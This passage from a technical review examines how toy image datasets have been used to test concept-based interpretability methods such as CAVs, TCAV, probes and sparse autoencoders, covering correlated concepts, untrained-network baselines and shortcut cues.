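A third test is more convincing because it changes the network. Pahde and colleagues trained networks to use the timestamp or the brightness as a shortcut, then trained them further with a penalty on sensitivity along the CAV. If the CAV points in the right direction, the network should stop using the shortcut. The table gives accuracy on test images that all contain the timestamp or the added brightness. The middle column for each concept shows the best result from four kinds of classifier.

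| Network | Timestamp: uncorrected | Best classifier | Pattern-based | Brightness: uncorrected | Best classifier | Pattern-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 37% | 69% | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| ResNet50 | 51% | 69% | 71% | 48% | 55% | 59% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 67% | 72% | 46% | 75% | 75% |
| Vision transformer | 67% | 72% | 73% | 38% | 62% | 61% |

The pattern-based CAV was much better for timestamps in VGG16, but elsewhere its advantage was at most five percentage points, and in the vision transformer it had almost none. It also needed no tuning, whereas the best type of classifier varied. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifiers when the aim is to detect a concept rather than to measure or remove its effect.

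Taking averages works only if everything else is balanced between the two groups. Suppose the table of backgrounds left out bright images without the concept and dark images with it. The difference between the averages would then be (2, 1), which is 27 degrees away from the correct direction, (1, 0), because images with the concept would also have brighter backgrounds on average. The classifier with the widest margin happens to find the correct direction in this case. A pattern-based CAV therefore removes the influence of unrelated features, but not of features that tend to occur with the concept.

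### Correlated concepts after Elements

Researchers disagree about whether CAVs for correlated concepts should be kept apart. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, wanted them to be similar. They used handwritten digits in which each digit always had its own colour, and checked whether each digit's vector was closest to the vector for its colour. This was always true for CAVs, and true 87% of the time on average for a concept embedding model, a kind of bottleneck model that represents each concept by a vector.

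Raman and colleagues count this as a success for CAVs, while Nicolson and colleagues treat the same similarity between "red" and "triangle" as a source of misleading explanations. Which view is right depends on what the vectors are for, because similar vectors describe a dataset in which the two concepts go together but make it impossible to measure the effect of one concept alone. The perfect result for CAVs is also unsurprising, because the same images were used for each digit and its colour.

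Raman and colleagues also tested whether each concept kept the same nearest neighbours when they retrained the network or slightly altered the data. CAVs did poorly on both tests on dSprites, but this is weak evidence against them. The concepts in dSprites were only weakly correlated, so small changes could easily reorder the neighbours. Even vectors built directly from the concept labels, which were meant as an upper limit, scored below 0.5 when the data were altered.

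Later work has mostly tried to separate correlated concepts. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) drew FunnyBirds images in which each type of beak had a 70% chance of appearing with a particular type of tail. They then adjusted pattern-based CAVs by penalising any pair that wasn't perpendicular. The CAVs became almost perpendicular and remained nearly as good at detecting their concepts as before.

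However, Erogullari and colleagues note that too strong a penalty is likely to produce random perpendicular directions that no longer match the concepts. The method also needs some images in which one concept appears without the other. In FunnyBirds, 30% of the birds with a given beak had a different tail, but the two-way version of Elements has no red squares or blue triangles from which to learn the difference between colour and shape.

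In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) measured how often existing methods credit the wrong concept. They used ToyBrains, a generator that draws simple shapes with adjustable positions, colours and intensities, and trained 90 networks on its images. Of 100 candidate concepts, 85 had no influence on the networks' activations, although some were correlated with concepts that did. When this correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that ordinary probes assigned to the irrelevant concepts increased 8- to 12-fold.

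Classifier-based and pattern-based CAVs had similar trouble with correlated concepts. In the two layers before the output, these concepts and two shortcuts built into the data caused most of the error of every existing method. Rane and colleagues' method, ICON, analyses all the concepts together and assigns any shared influence to the concept that contributes most. Its errors in these layers were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternatives, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match with the true importances) to 1 (complete disagreement).

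Giving shared influence to the strongest concept is a convention, and it can't identify the right concept when two always occur together. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend checking ICON's results with further tests, such as images that break the correlation. For a network trained on the two-way version of Elements, these would be images of red squares and blue triangles. If the network's score for "striped triangles" stayed high for a striped blue triangle and fell for a striped red square, that would be good evidence that it relied on shape.

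## What have toy images shown about methods that discover, locate or build in concepts?

A test of concept discovery needs a task that depends on a known list of concepts. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, built such a task with the 15-shape set mentioned earlier and used it to compare their discovery method with older ones.

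Each of the 15 shapes has a 50% chance of appearing in an image, independently of the others, and takes one of seven colours at random. The network predicts 15 yes-or-no labels, which depend only on the first five shapes. For example, one label is "yes" if shape 3 is present, and another is "yes" if shape 2 or shape 5 is present. A discovery method limited to five concepts should therefore return those first five shapes.

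### Measuring whether the concepts are enough

The method looks for concept vectors that are sufficient to recover the network's predictions. For each patch of an image, it multiplies the activations by each concept vector to get a score, and sets low scores to zero. A small extra network converts these scores back into activations, which the remaining layers of the original network turn into a prediction. The completeness score is the accuracy of these predictions above chance, divided by the original network's accuracy above chance. If the original network is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time and the predictions from concept scores are right 80% of the time, completeness is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75.

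Yeh and colleagues argue that TCAV can miss concepts that matter only in combination. Their example is the exclusive or (XOR), which for two shapes means that the label is "yes" if exactly one of them is present. Let a be 1 if shape A is present and 0 if not, and define b in the same way for shape B. A network could compute the score a + b − 2ab, which changes at the rate 1 − 2b as a increases:

| Shapes present | Score for "yes" | Effect of a small step towards A |
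|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | +1 |
| A only | 1 | +1 |
| B only | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 0 | −1 |

TCAV uses the images labelled "yes", which are the two middle rows. A step towards A raises the score for "yes" in one row and lowers it in the other, so the TCAV scores for A and, likewise, B are both 0.5, the same as for a random direction. Yet the two shapes together determine the label completely, so their joint completeness is 1, while either shape alone has a completeness of 0.

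Yeh and colleagues divide the credit among the concepts using Shapley values, a method from game theory. They consider every order in which the concepts could be added and average how much each one increases completeness. In the XOR example, the first shape added doesn't increase completeness and the second increases it by 1, so each shape gets half the credit.

### Which shapes the methods found

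Twenty graduate students judged the results. For each concept vector, they saw the ten image patches closest to it and chose the shape that most of the patches had in common. Each student judged two methods, and eight students judged each method.

| Method | Relevant shapes identified, out of 5 | Answers matching the majority, out of 5 | Automatic match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
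| Principal components | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.88 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.86 |
| ACE, using square patches | 3.0 | 4.6 | 0.74 |
| ACE, using image segments | 2.75 | 4.75 | – |

Principal components are the directions in which the activations vary most, and k-means groups similar activations and returns the centre of each group. The automatic match is how accurately the best vector for each relevant shape detects that shape, where 0.5 is chance. A student who chose shapes at random would identify about 1.5 relevant ones.

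The students mostly agreed with one another even about ACE, so its patches usually shared a recognisable shape. But some of its concepts were duplicates. One principal component showed two shapes in all ten patches, and one k-means concept was unrelated to the labels.

The XOR problem probably doesn't explain ACE's low score, although ACE uses TCAV scores to choose among its clusters. Only five of the 15 labels involve an XOR. Each relevant shape also affects at least one label in a simpler way, either alone or as one of several shapes that are each enough for a "yes", so TCAV could have detected its influence there.

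Yeh and colleagues designed both the test and the winning method, and the two are closely matched. Their method learns vectors that help predict the labels, and the test counts a shape as correct only if it affects the labels. Principal components and k-means don't use the labels. If they return a shape that the network detects but doesn't use to predict the labels, they may still have described the activations accurately. The researchers also asked every method for exactly five concepts, but nobody would know the right number for a network trained on photographs.

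ACE may work better on photographs, where its segments can follow the edges of fur, grass or sky. Flat shapes have no such surfaces, and their random colours could lead ACE to group segments by colour instead of shape. But replacing the segments with square patches raised its score only from 2.75 to 3.0, so the segments can't be the main problem.

High completeness doesn't guarantee that each vector stands for one nameable concept. Vectors for "A plus B" and "A minus B" can carry the same information as separate vectors for A and B. Yeh and colleagues therefore also reward vectors that lie close to their nearest patches and far from one another. On the toy images, this worked over a fairly wide range of settings. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, their method again had the highest completeness, but it was the only one trained to maximise that score. The photographs also had no list of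 correct concepts, so there was no way to count how many each method had found.

### Locating a concept

A vector that detects stars may respond to the star itself or to something else in the image. Lucieri and colleagues tested which on SCDB, the dataset of imitation skin lesions, which has a mask for each small shape. They fitted linear classifiers for the ten concepts and compared two ways of finding the pixels that affect a classifier's score.

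One way to locate a concept is to cover part of the image with a black square, 30 pixels wide, and record how the concept score changes. Moving the square ten pixels at a time produces a map of the whole image. The other way uses gradients. It keeps only the activations with the largest weights in the CAV, about a tenth of the total, and calculates how sensitive they are to each pixel. Lucieri and colleagues repeated this calculation 15 times with random noise and combined the results in two ways.

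To score a map, they kept the top 2% of its pixels and compared them with the mask. Covering patches gave the best recall. On average, the selected pixels included 68% of the mask, compared with 38% and 36% for the two gradient versions. A random 2% of pixels would include about 2% of the mask. For most concepts relevant to the class, covering patches gave a recall of over 80%.

The best overlap was much lower, at 26%. Overlap is measured as intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the selected pixels and the mask divided by the total area they cover together. Part of the reason for the low figure is that every map selects 2% of the image, whatever the shape's size. If a single image had a recall of 68% and an overlap of 26%, the selected area would be about 2.3 times as large as the mask. Even a map that included the entire mask would then have an overlap of only 44%. The extra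 area also makes high recall easier. For large shapes, the fixed area limits recall instead, since 2% of the image can't include more than half of a mask that occupies 4%.

The circular masks lower the overlap further, because even a perfect tracing of an equilateral triangle would have an overlap of only 41%. The masks may also affect the comparison between methods, because moving a square across the image tends to produce compact blobs, which fit a circle better than the scattered pixels of a gradient map. But the gradient maps also failed in a more basic way, often highlighting other small shapes and, for some concepts, missing the target in almost every image.

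Lucieri and colleagues conclude that more complex networks represent concepts better. Average recall and overlap did increase with complexity, but their own table of probe accuracies shows the opposite:

| Network, from simplest to most complex | Image accuracy | Average probe accuracy for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 97.5% | 85.7% |
| ResNet50 | 93.5% | 81.1% |
| SE-ResNeXt-50 | 95.6% | 72.8% |

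Both results can be true because they measure different things. The localisation test uses only images that contain the concept, including those in which the classifier failed to detect it. A classifier with a badly placed threshold could misclassify many images while its score still dropped whenever a patch covered the right shape. Conversely, a classifier could often be right by relying on other shapes that tend to appear with the concept. The results therefore don't support a general claim that complex networks have better concepts.

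### The same maps on faces

Lucieri and colleagues then applied the method to CelebA, which contains 202,599 photographs of faces labelled for 40 attributes. They trained SE-ResNeXt-50 to classify the faces as male or female, which it did with 98.6% accuracy, and fitted concept classifiers for attributes such as lipstick and baldness. CelebA has no masks for these attributes, so the researchers could only inspect the maps.

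Some facial-hair maps looked wrong, although probe accuracy for all the facial-hair concepts was above 80%. The maps for "sideburns" highlighted beards in general, and those for "goatee" and "moustache" rarely differed. Lucieri and colleagues suggest that the network had learned a general concept of facial hair, because distinguishing styles wouldn't help it tell men from women. The maps for "bald" covered foreheads and bald areas very well, but the classifier often mistook hats for baldness.

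Inspecting a map works less well when the map looks right. The maps for "lipstick" were centred on the lips, but the researchers acknowledge that the network may have learned the difference between typical male and female lips instead of lipstick. Drawn faces with and without lipstick could help show which it learned.

Covering patches may also be less reliable on faces. In SCDB the background is black, so a black square outside the large shape looks like ordinary background. On a face, the same square creates an image unlike anything in the training set, and the concept score may change for that reason alone. Lucieri and colleagues mention this general problem and suggest filling the covered area with realistic content.

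### Supplying the concepts and the rules

A concept bottleneck model without concept labels can learn the wrong concepts, as the odd-or-even digit task showed. FLUENT, the method of Mirhaji and colleagues, starts with both concept labels and a list of possible rules. It tests whether a fixed vocabulary is enough to find the correct rule, but it isn't a bottleneck model because it doesn't change how the network classifies images.

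FLUENT uses the activations of a network pretrained on other images. Mirhaji and colleagues use these activations to train one classifier that predicts the class and a linear classifier for each of the 16 invented patterns. They also measure each classifier's error rate. For a new image, FLUENT gives each rule a weight based on how likely the classifiers' predictions would be if that rule were true.

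Suppose one rule says that striped images belong to class 1, and another says that plain images belong to class 2. The class predictor answers "class 1", but it gives that answer for 40% of class 1 images and 30% of class 2 images, so its answer is weak evidence. The stripe detector answers "no stripes", which it does for 10% of striped images and 90% of plain ones. If half of all images are striped, the weights are

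- striped, class 1: 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.02
- plain, class 2: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.135

FLUENT would choose the second rule with a confidence of 0.135 / 0.155, or 87%, despite the predicted class.

The invented patterns come with a correct class, a correct list of concepts and one correct rule for each image, so Mirhaji and colleagues could measure all three. They tested 12 pretrained networks on 300 images. The proportion of correct rules ranged from 47.7% to 96.7%. Four of the networks show how differently the measures can behave:

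| Network | Class accuracy | Concept accuracy | Correct rule | Class implied by chosen rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.0% | 79.9% | 69.7% | 85.3% |
| ConvNeXt V2, pretrained without labels | 94.7% | 56.9% | 54.0% | 94.0% |
| ConvNeXt V2, also trained with labels | 99.3% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 99.7% |
| Vision transformer (DINO) | 99.7% | 92.8% | 96.7% | 99.7% |

The ConvNeXt version pretrained without labels predicted the class well, but its concept classifiers did little better than guessing. Each class has two possible rules, so guessing between them when the class is known would be right half the time. FLUENT chose the correct rule 54.0% of the time. High class accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concepts in the rule can be read from the network's activations.

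With ResNet-50, concept evidence made up for a poor class predictor. The chosen rule implied the correct class for 85.3% of images, while the class predictor was correct for 39.0%. This result depended on having enough labelled examples. When Mirhaji and colleagues used 100 positive and 100 negative examples per concept instead of 500 of each, only 35.3% of the chosen rules were correct.

FLUENT can tolerate some mistakes about concepts. Each rule mentions eight concepts, and if eight independent classifiers were each right 93% of the time, they would all be right for only about 56% of images. Yet the better ConvNeXt version led to the correct rule for 93.7% of images. The predicted class usually leaves only two plausible rules, and one wrong concept may not change which of them fits better.

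These results don't show that the class predictor follows the chosen rule. Mirhaji and colleagues say that FLUENT interprets the image using the experts' criteria and does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning. With ResNet-50, wrong class predictions often came with a correct rule. FLUENT also highlights where it finds each concept, but the researchers didn't measure how accurate these highlights are.

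They then tried FLUENT on photographs of three groups of bees, with four concepts and one rule per group. The chosen rule matched the group's rule for 43.8% to 98.2% of images, depending on the network. This time, the class implied by the rule was less accurate than the original class prediction for all 12 networks, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. Confidence was also too high with the better ConvNeXt version, averaging 0.967 although only 85.8% of the chosen rules were correct.

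The researchers suggest that concepts learned from selected examples may be hidden or hard to see in field photographs. The bee labels can't be used to check this, because every bee in a group has the same concept labels whether or not the features are visible. A bee labelled as carrying pollen on its hind legs might have its legs out of view. All 600 test photographs were also among the images used to measure the class predictor's mistakes, so even the high scores are less reliable than those for the drawn patterns.

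### Sparse autoencoders on collages

Sparse autoencoders need no list of concepts, but they can return different features each time they are trained. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained the same autoencoder several times on activations from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, changing only the random starting point. When they paired the most similar features from different runs, the cosine similarity averaged only 0.54 for a common design that keeps a fixed number of features active.

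Fel and colleagues address this by restricting the directions that features can have. In an archetypal autoencoder, each direction must be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights. If the only activations were (1, 0) and (0, 1), then (0.5, 0.5) would be allowed but (1, −1) would not. For large datasets, they average over 32,000 cluster centres instead of every activation. A relaxed version, which allows small departures from these averages, raised the average cosine to 0.93.

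Stable features can still be wrong, so Fel and colleagues also tested whether the features matched known objects. They used an image generator to make 12 collections of objects, such as gems, birds and playing cards, with 9 to 20 objects in each. A program then combined four objects at a time into collages. The researchers passed the collages through four pretrained networks and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations, with exactly as many features as there were objects.

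For each object, they then looked for the feature and threshold that best predicted whether the object was in the image. On average across the collections, standard autoencoders were right 80 to 83% of the time, depending on the network and the design. Principal components were also right 80 to 83% of the time, and archetypal autoencoders were right 94 to 96% of the time.

The lower figures are even less impressive than they look. If each collage contains four different objects, a detector that always answers "absent" is right 56% of the time for a collection of nine objects and 80% of the time for a collection of 20. The standard autoencoders may therefore have learned very little about objects in the larger collections, but the archetypal versions clearly did better than this baseline.

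As with the 15 shapes, the test and the winning method came from the same researchers, who gave every method the correct number of concepts. The test also treats each object, such as a particular gem, as a whole, so it can't show whether an autoencoder would separate a gem's colour from its shape. A set like Elements could test that.

### When one feature is not enough

Fel and colleagues test whether each object has a single feature that matches it. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show why a concept can fail such a test even though the autoencoder has captured it. They treat a concept as a set of points in the space of activations. In a basic autoencoder, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept only if a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else.

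In the earlier four-corner example, no line separates the red images at (0, 0) and (1, 1) from the blue ones at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but two features together can. If x and y are the two activations, let one feature be active when x − y < 0.5 and the other when y − x < 0.5. Both features are active for the red images and only one is active for each blue image, so the two together represent "red", though neither does alone.

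More generally, Zhang and colleagues prove that enough features can isolate a concept in this way if the smallest convex region around it contains none of the other points, even as limits. For example, several boundaries together can separate a cluster from others that surround it. They illustrate this with clusters of two-dimensional points, not images. The proof shows that suitable features can exist, but not that training will find them.

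Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, do allow several features per concept, up to three. They start with the feature that best matches the concept, then add features that cover examples the first one missed. They criticise the collages for lacking visual richness, which may make them a poor test of larger autoencoders, and instead use photographs labelled with birds' attributes or everyday objects.

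This matched concepts better than using one feature, but every type of autoencoder still scored well below linear classifiers trained with concept labels. The network's activations therefore contained some information about the concepts in a form that the matching procedure could not detect.

Part of the gap may come from the procedure, which counts a concept as present if any of the chosen features is active. This works if one feature responds to striped bellies on small birds and another to striped bellies on large birds, but not if one responds to stripes and another to bellies, because a bird with a striped wing and a plain belly would also count. The red and blue example has the same problem, since at least one of the two features is active in each of the four images. Both cases need a rule that requires both features to be active.

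### Measures that need no known concepts

Most researchers evaluate vision autoencoders without a list of correct concepts. Common measures include how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations and how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. Klotz and colleagues tested several of these measures on an autoencoder with random weights, which shouldn't have learned any concepts. It scored higher than the trained autoencoders on a measure that compares how images are arranged before and after encoding, and almost the same on one based on the similarity of the images that activate each feature. It scored clearly lower on Klotz and colleagues' own matching score and on a score based on pairs of edited photographs.

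Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that such measures also give conflicting results. They trained 27 autoencoders, one for each combination of three designs, three pretrained networks and three photograph collections. All of them rebuilt the activations well, but this didn't predict whether their features were interpretable. Two measures designed for interpretability were also not strongly correlated. One used the similarity of images, and the other tested whether a language model could describe a feature and then predict where it would be active. Chiaburu and colleagues take this as support for testing explanations against known answers.

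Synthetic data can show directly that choosing an autoencoder by reconstruction accuracy alone can select the one that is worse at recovering concepts. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) generated activations on a 16-by-16 grid from known concepts that tend to continue from one position to the next, as they do across neighbouring patches of a photograph. An autoencoder designed to expect this continuity recovered the concepts better than a standard one, but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

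The researchers avoided generating data that exactly followed their method's assumptions, because the method's success would then have been unsurprising. The data still had the continuity that the method assumes, so the test favours it somewhat. The researchers also found that the loss in reconstruction isn't inevitable and depends on how the autoencoder limits the number of active features.

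## Are simple concepts too easy a test?

A linear classifier can often detect red objects from the activations of a network with random weights. A method may therefore find "red" in a trained network because the concept is easy to detect, not because the method is good or because of anything the network has learned.

Researchers often assume that a network has learned any concept they can find in it. *FastCAV* (2025), a paper on computing CAVs more efficiently, treats a layer as having learned a concept if a classifier can separate the concept's images from random images at that layer. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested how much classifiers can separate before a network has learned anything.

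### What classifiers can read from an untrained network

Hermann and Lampinen passed Trifeature images and Navon figures through untrained copies of ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They fitted linear classifiers to predict each property from the activations of the upper layers. Each property in Trifeature had seven possible values, so guessing would be right 14% of the time.

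The classifiers identified colour perfectly from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They were less accurate on shape and least accurate on texture, though still clearly better than chance. On the Navon figures, they identified both the large letter (shape) and the small one (texture) more than 60% of the time from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but only about 25% of the time from ResNet-50. Guessing would be right 4.3% of the time. What an untrained network preserves therefore depends on its design as well as on the concept.

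Accuracy fell in AlexNet's later layers. Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed these layers to as few as 29 units, which may explain part of the drop.

A small example shows why random weights don't destroy colour. Suppose an image has an amount of red r and an amount of green g, and two activations have the random weights below, followed by a ReLU:

| Image | ReLU(0.8r − 0.3g) | ReLU(−0.5r + 0.9g) |
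|---|---|---|
| Red (r = 1, g = 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Green (r = 0, g = 1) | 0 | 0.9 |

The first activation is larger for red and the second is larger for green, so a flat boundary separates the colours even though nobody chose the weights to do this. With thousands of random activations, some combination will almost certainly identify the colour. Shape and texture are probably harder to recover because they depend on how pixels are arranged.

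Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks to classify one property while the others had no relation to the label. Training made the relevant property easier to read from the network, unless it could already be read perfectly. The other properties became harder to read than in the untrained network, but accuracy stayed above chance. A network trained only to classify shape can therefore still contain a good deal of information about colour, left over from its random starting point. Rane and colleagues cite a similar finding by Ravichander and colleagues, whose probes recovered concepts with high accuracy even when they were irrelevant to the task.

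### The untrained network as a baseline

If a probe detects "red" with 99% accuracy in a trained network, training may have strengthened the concept, left it alone or slightly weakened it. To find out, a researcher has to fit the same kind of probe, with the same images and at the same layer, to an untrained copy of the network. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Concept | Probe accuracy before training | Probe accuracy after training | Gain |
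|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 99% | 99% | None |
| Triangle | 55% | 80% | 25 percentage points |

Training cut the probe's errors on "triangle" from 45% to 20% but did not improve its results on "red". The 99% accuracy on "red" is therefore no evidence that the network learned the concept, although "red" would look better learned than "triangle" if only the trained network were tested.

Unchanged probe accuracy after training isn't evidence that the network ignores red, because accuracy had almost no room to rise. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify colours, probe accuracy for colour couldn't improve in layers where it was already perfect, even though colour was the whole task. Redrawing the objects in another colour would better test whether the network uses red. A fall in probe accuracy would be more informative than no change, since it would mean that training had made red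 harder to read.

The same caution applies to the high probe accuracy for shapes in Elements, since it isn't clear how much of it came from training.

The significance test Kim and colleagues used doesn't fill this gap, because it varies the random images but not the network. An untrained baseline is also harder to interpret for TCAV scores than for probe accuracy. A network with random weights still produces class scores, and some will rise with the amount of red by chance. A TCAV score far from 0.5 could then be correct even though the network has learned nothing.

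Comparisons with untrained networks have changed researchers' conclusions outside toy images. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) studied a network that designs molecules. Linear probes could read chemical properties from its activations, but they did essentially as well on an untrained network of the same design. For drug-likeness, the probes' scores on the two networks differed by no more than 0.005. The researchers concluded that the high scores came from the network's design and the way it receives information about atoms, not from training.

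As two further controls, they shuffled the labels, which should reduce a sound probe to chance, and fitted the probe to simple chemical descriptors, which shows what it can achieve without any network. For toy images, raw pixels would replace the descriptors.

Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, found a similar problem in microscopy. On a task that matches related genes using images of cells, untrained vision transformers did about as well as pretrained ones, and even a single layer of random filters was competitive. On another task, which matches images of cells treated with the same compound, pretrained networks did better overall. But one compound scored higher than another despite a smaller relative improvement over the untrained networks, much like "red" and "triangle" in the table above. Svatko and colleagues recommend always reporting untrained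 baselines.

### When either of two cues is enough

When several properties predict the label, how easy each one is to learn also affects what a network learns. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on Trifeature images in which each shape always had its own colour, so either property was enough to classify the image. They fitted their linear classifiers to other images, in which shape and colour were unrelated. This avoids a weakness of the two-way version of Elements, where the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" both came from images of red triangles.

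In AlexNet, colour remained almost perfectly readable, but shape was much less so. In some layers, shape was even harder to read than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly. When shape was paired with texture instead of colour, the networks favoured shape. ResNet-50 showed the same order of preference, which matches how easily the classifiers could read each property from the untrained networks.

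These results describe what a network represents, but not which cue determines its answers. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, using a coloured version of dSprites. In their training images, colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the same three classes perfectly. Their test images mixed the properties, so an object could have the colour of class 1 and the shape of class 2. A network that relied only on colour would be right every time if colour defined the correct answer, but only a third of the time if shape did.

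Scimeca and colleagues tested a simple feedforward network, a small ResNet and a vision transformer, and all three relied on colour far more than on any other cue. Only the ResNet also made some use of the other properties. When they removed colour as a cue, size took its place. They suggest that networks rely on simple cues because far more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complicated ones.

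Another explanation is that colour changes more of the image. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) found that across raw images of red and green handwritten digits, colour accounted for more of the variation than the digits did. The paper links this to networks using colour as a shortcut early in training.

The size of an object can have a similar effect even if both cues are colours. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) drew images of a circle and a square, each with a colour that partly predicted the class. As the circle grew relative to the square, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle's colour. With a large enough circle, the network relied on that colour too heavily, even when it predicted the class less well than the square's. In related experiments without images, linear networks showed little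 of this bias, but adding one non-linear layer produced it, and deeper networks showed more of it.

An easy cue can also displace a more predictive one. Hermann and Lampinen trained a five-layer network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each list contained an easy cue that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half contained a hard cue based on XOR. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy one even when that matched only 80% of the time. The hard cue was then difficult to recover from the network's activations, even with non-linear classifiers.

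This network was small and trained on only 256 examples. The preference for easy cues also has limits. When the easy cue matched the label 65% of the time, the network learned it first but relied on it less as it learned the hard one. In the Trifeature experiments where one property determined the label and another matched it at most 90% of the time, training always strengthened the first. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) also found that a network began to use a more abstract cue once the simpler one contained false patterns.

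### What this means for correlated toy images

In the two-way version of Elements, a network can learn the class "striped triangle" by detecting stripes and red, and the experiments with redundant cues suggest that it might well do so. The CAV labelled "triangle" would then mostly describe colour.

The one-way version is less risky in this respect. Many of its triangles aren't red, so a network that relied only on red would miss them. Colour is also part of the rule for other classes in Elements, so representing it separately is useful for classification. In the Trifeature experiments, each network had only one label to predict.

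ConceptShapes is a harder case. Its setting s controls how closely the colours, stripes and other labelled properties follow the class. If s is 0.98 and each class has its own typical pattern of five properties, about 90% of images match their class's pattern, so a network could reach at least that accuracy while ignoring the shapes. The shapes are fully reliable, which favours learning them, but several of the other properties are easier to detect. Testing the network on new images with s set to 0.5 would show how much it depends on those properties.

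### Easy features take up more of the activations

In the experiments with redundant cues, a network could ignore a property with little effect on its performance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied networks that needed both an easy property and a hard one. They trained a network on lists of 32 zeros and ones to give two separate answers. The easy answer was the value of one particular input, and the hard answer was whether four other inputs contained an odd number of 1s.

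The network got both answers right on every test example. But a follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations just before the output, while the hard one explained about 5%. The variance a feature explains is the share of the variation in the activations that can be predicted from the feature's value.

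For example, suppose the easy feature sets one activation to 3 or −3, and the hard feature sets another to 1 or −1, with every combination equally common. The variances are then 9 and 1. The network can recover both features perfectly from the signs of the activations. But if a researcher keeps only the direction in which the activations vary most, that direction captures 90% of the variance and loses the hard feature completely.

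Lampinen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they reduced the activations to their principal components. Two components preserved the easy answer perfectly, but the hard answer stayed at chance until they kept at least four. They expect sparse autoencoders to have the same weakness, because these are trained to reconstruct the activations, and omitting a low-variance feature adds little error. The completeness score described earlier should be less affected, since it measures how well the concepts recover the network's predictions.

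Concept vectors fitted with labelled examples also do better. Lampinen and colleagues computed a difference-of-means vector for each feature. Adding or subtracting enough of this vector reversed the network's answer about that feature for every test example, without changing its answer about the other feature. The hard feature needed smaller steps. A researcher can therefore find a concept that accounts for little of the variance, provided they know to look for it.

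Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning, since training the network on the hard feature first reduced it. Another part arises because a hard feature can be computed in several ways, and a network may store intermediate steps instead of the final answer. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of the feature's four inputs, the imbalance disappeared.

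The results for images depended on the network's design and the task. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to name the colour, texture and shape of a drawn object together. Plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly and ResNets represented shape most strongly, although both learned colour fastest and shape slowest. When each image had three objects and each question had only two possible answers, both designs favoured colour and texture over shape. A result from a small network on one toy dataset may therefore not carry over even to a slightly different design or task.

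More possible answers also generally seemed to produce a stronger representation. Objects in 3dshapes have ten hues but only four shapes, and partly for this reason, hue might account for more of the variance than shape in a network trained to predict both.

In the 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues consider whether "bias" is the right word, since easy and hard features involve different computations and the activations may simply reflect that. They argue that researchers who treat variance as a measure of importance will still draw biased conclusions. In their comparison, the activations of a network trained on both features were very similar to those of a network trained only on the easy feature, and very different from those of one trained only on the hard feature.

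Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs and found that simpler features tended to matter more for the network's answers. Simple features, such as colours, also appeared earlier in training than complex ones and were readable in every part of the network the researchers examined. Favouring easy features might therefore be less misleading in such a network than in the toy experiments, which made the easy and the harder feature equally important by design.

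### Why easy concepts are still useful

Simple concepts make it easier to find faults in a method. If a method fails on a concept that a probe can read almost perfectly, the failure is unlikely to be because the model doesn't represent the concept. In Elements, for example, the TCAV scores for "cross" conflicted between two layers even though probe accuracy was high in both. With a difficult medical concept, a poor probe might have explained the conflict. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that they could detect rulers and dark corners in skin images more accurately than medical features because rulers and dark corners are simpler.

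Failure on an easy concept is strong evidence against a method, but success does little to show that the method will work on harder concepts. The misleadingly high score for "red" in the one-way version of Elements is an example of such a failure, if redrawing the images confirms that the network ignores colour. A method that confuses two properties as distinct as red and triangular is unlikely to separate two similar signs of disease.

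### Making the test harder

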